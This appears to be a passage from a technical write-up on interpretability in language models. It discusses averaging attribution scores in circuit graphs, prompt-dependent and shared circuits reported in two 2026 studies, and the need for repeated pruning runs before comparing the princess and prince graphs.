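The top line adds up the attributions over all texts and permitted pairs of tokens. Dividing by the source's total importance gives an average per use, and dividing by the target's root-mean-square activation makes targets of different sizes comparable. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this average, as in the read-write score from *Weights Read and Write Features*, so a second version ignores the sign. A link with a strong average is worth testing, but only interventions on many prompts can establish that it does the same job each time.

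Work on other kinds of circuit suggests that comparing graphs by eye can mislead. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what causes each attention head to attend where it does. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the circuits fell into clusters that depended on the prompt. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2, while smaller changes in wording mattered most in Pythia-160M. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, so a graph whose nodes are whole heads could look the same even when the computation differed. Subcomponents are finer than heads and might reveal such differences.

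Different graphs can also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five models and varying how common the tokens were. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different links, but these links also worked on tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected the difference in small models trained to use two different rules, so weak tests alone don't explain the result.

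Repeated extractions under the same conditions also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the extraction several times and keeping the links that appear in most runs. The comparison between the princess and prince graphs needs a similar baseline. The princess graph has 55 subcomponents that the prince graph lacks, and without repeated prunings of the same prompt, it's unclear how many of them are related to gender.
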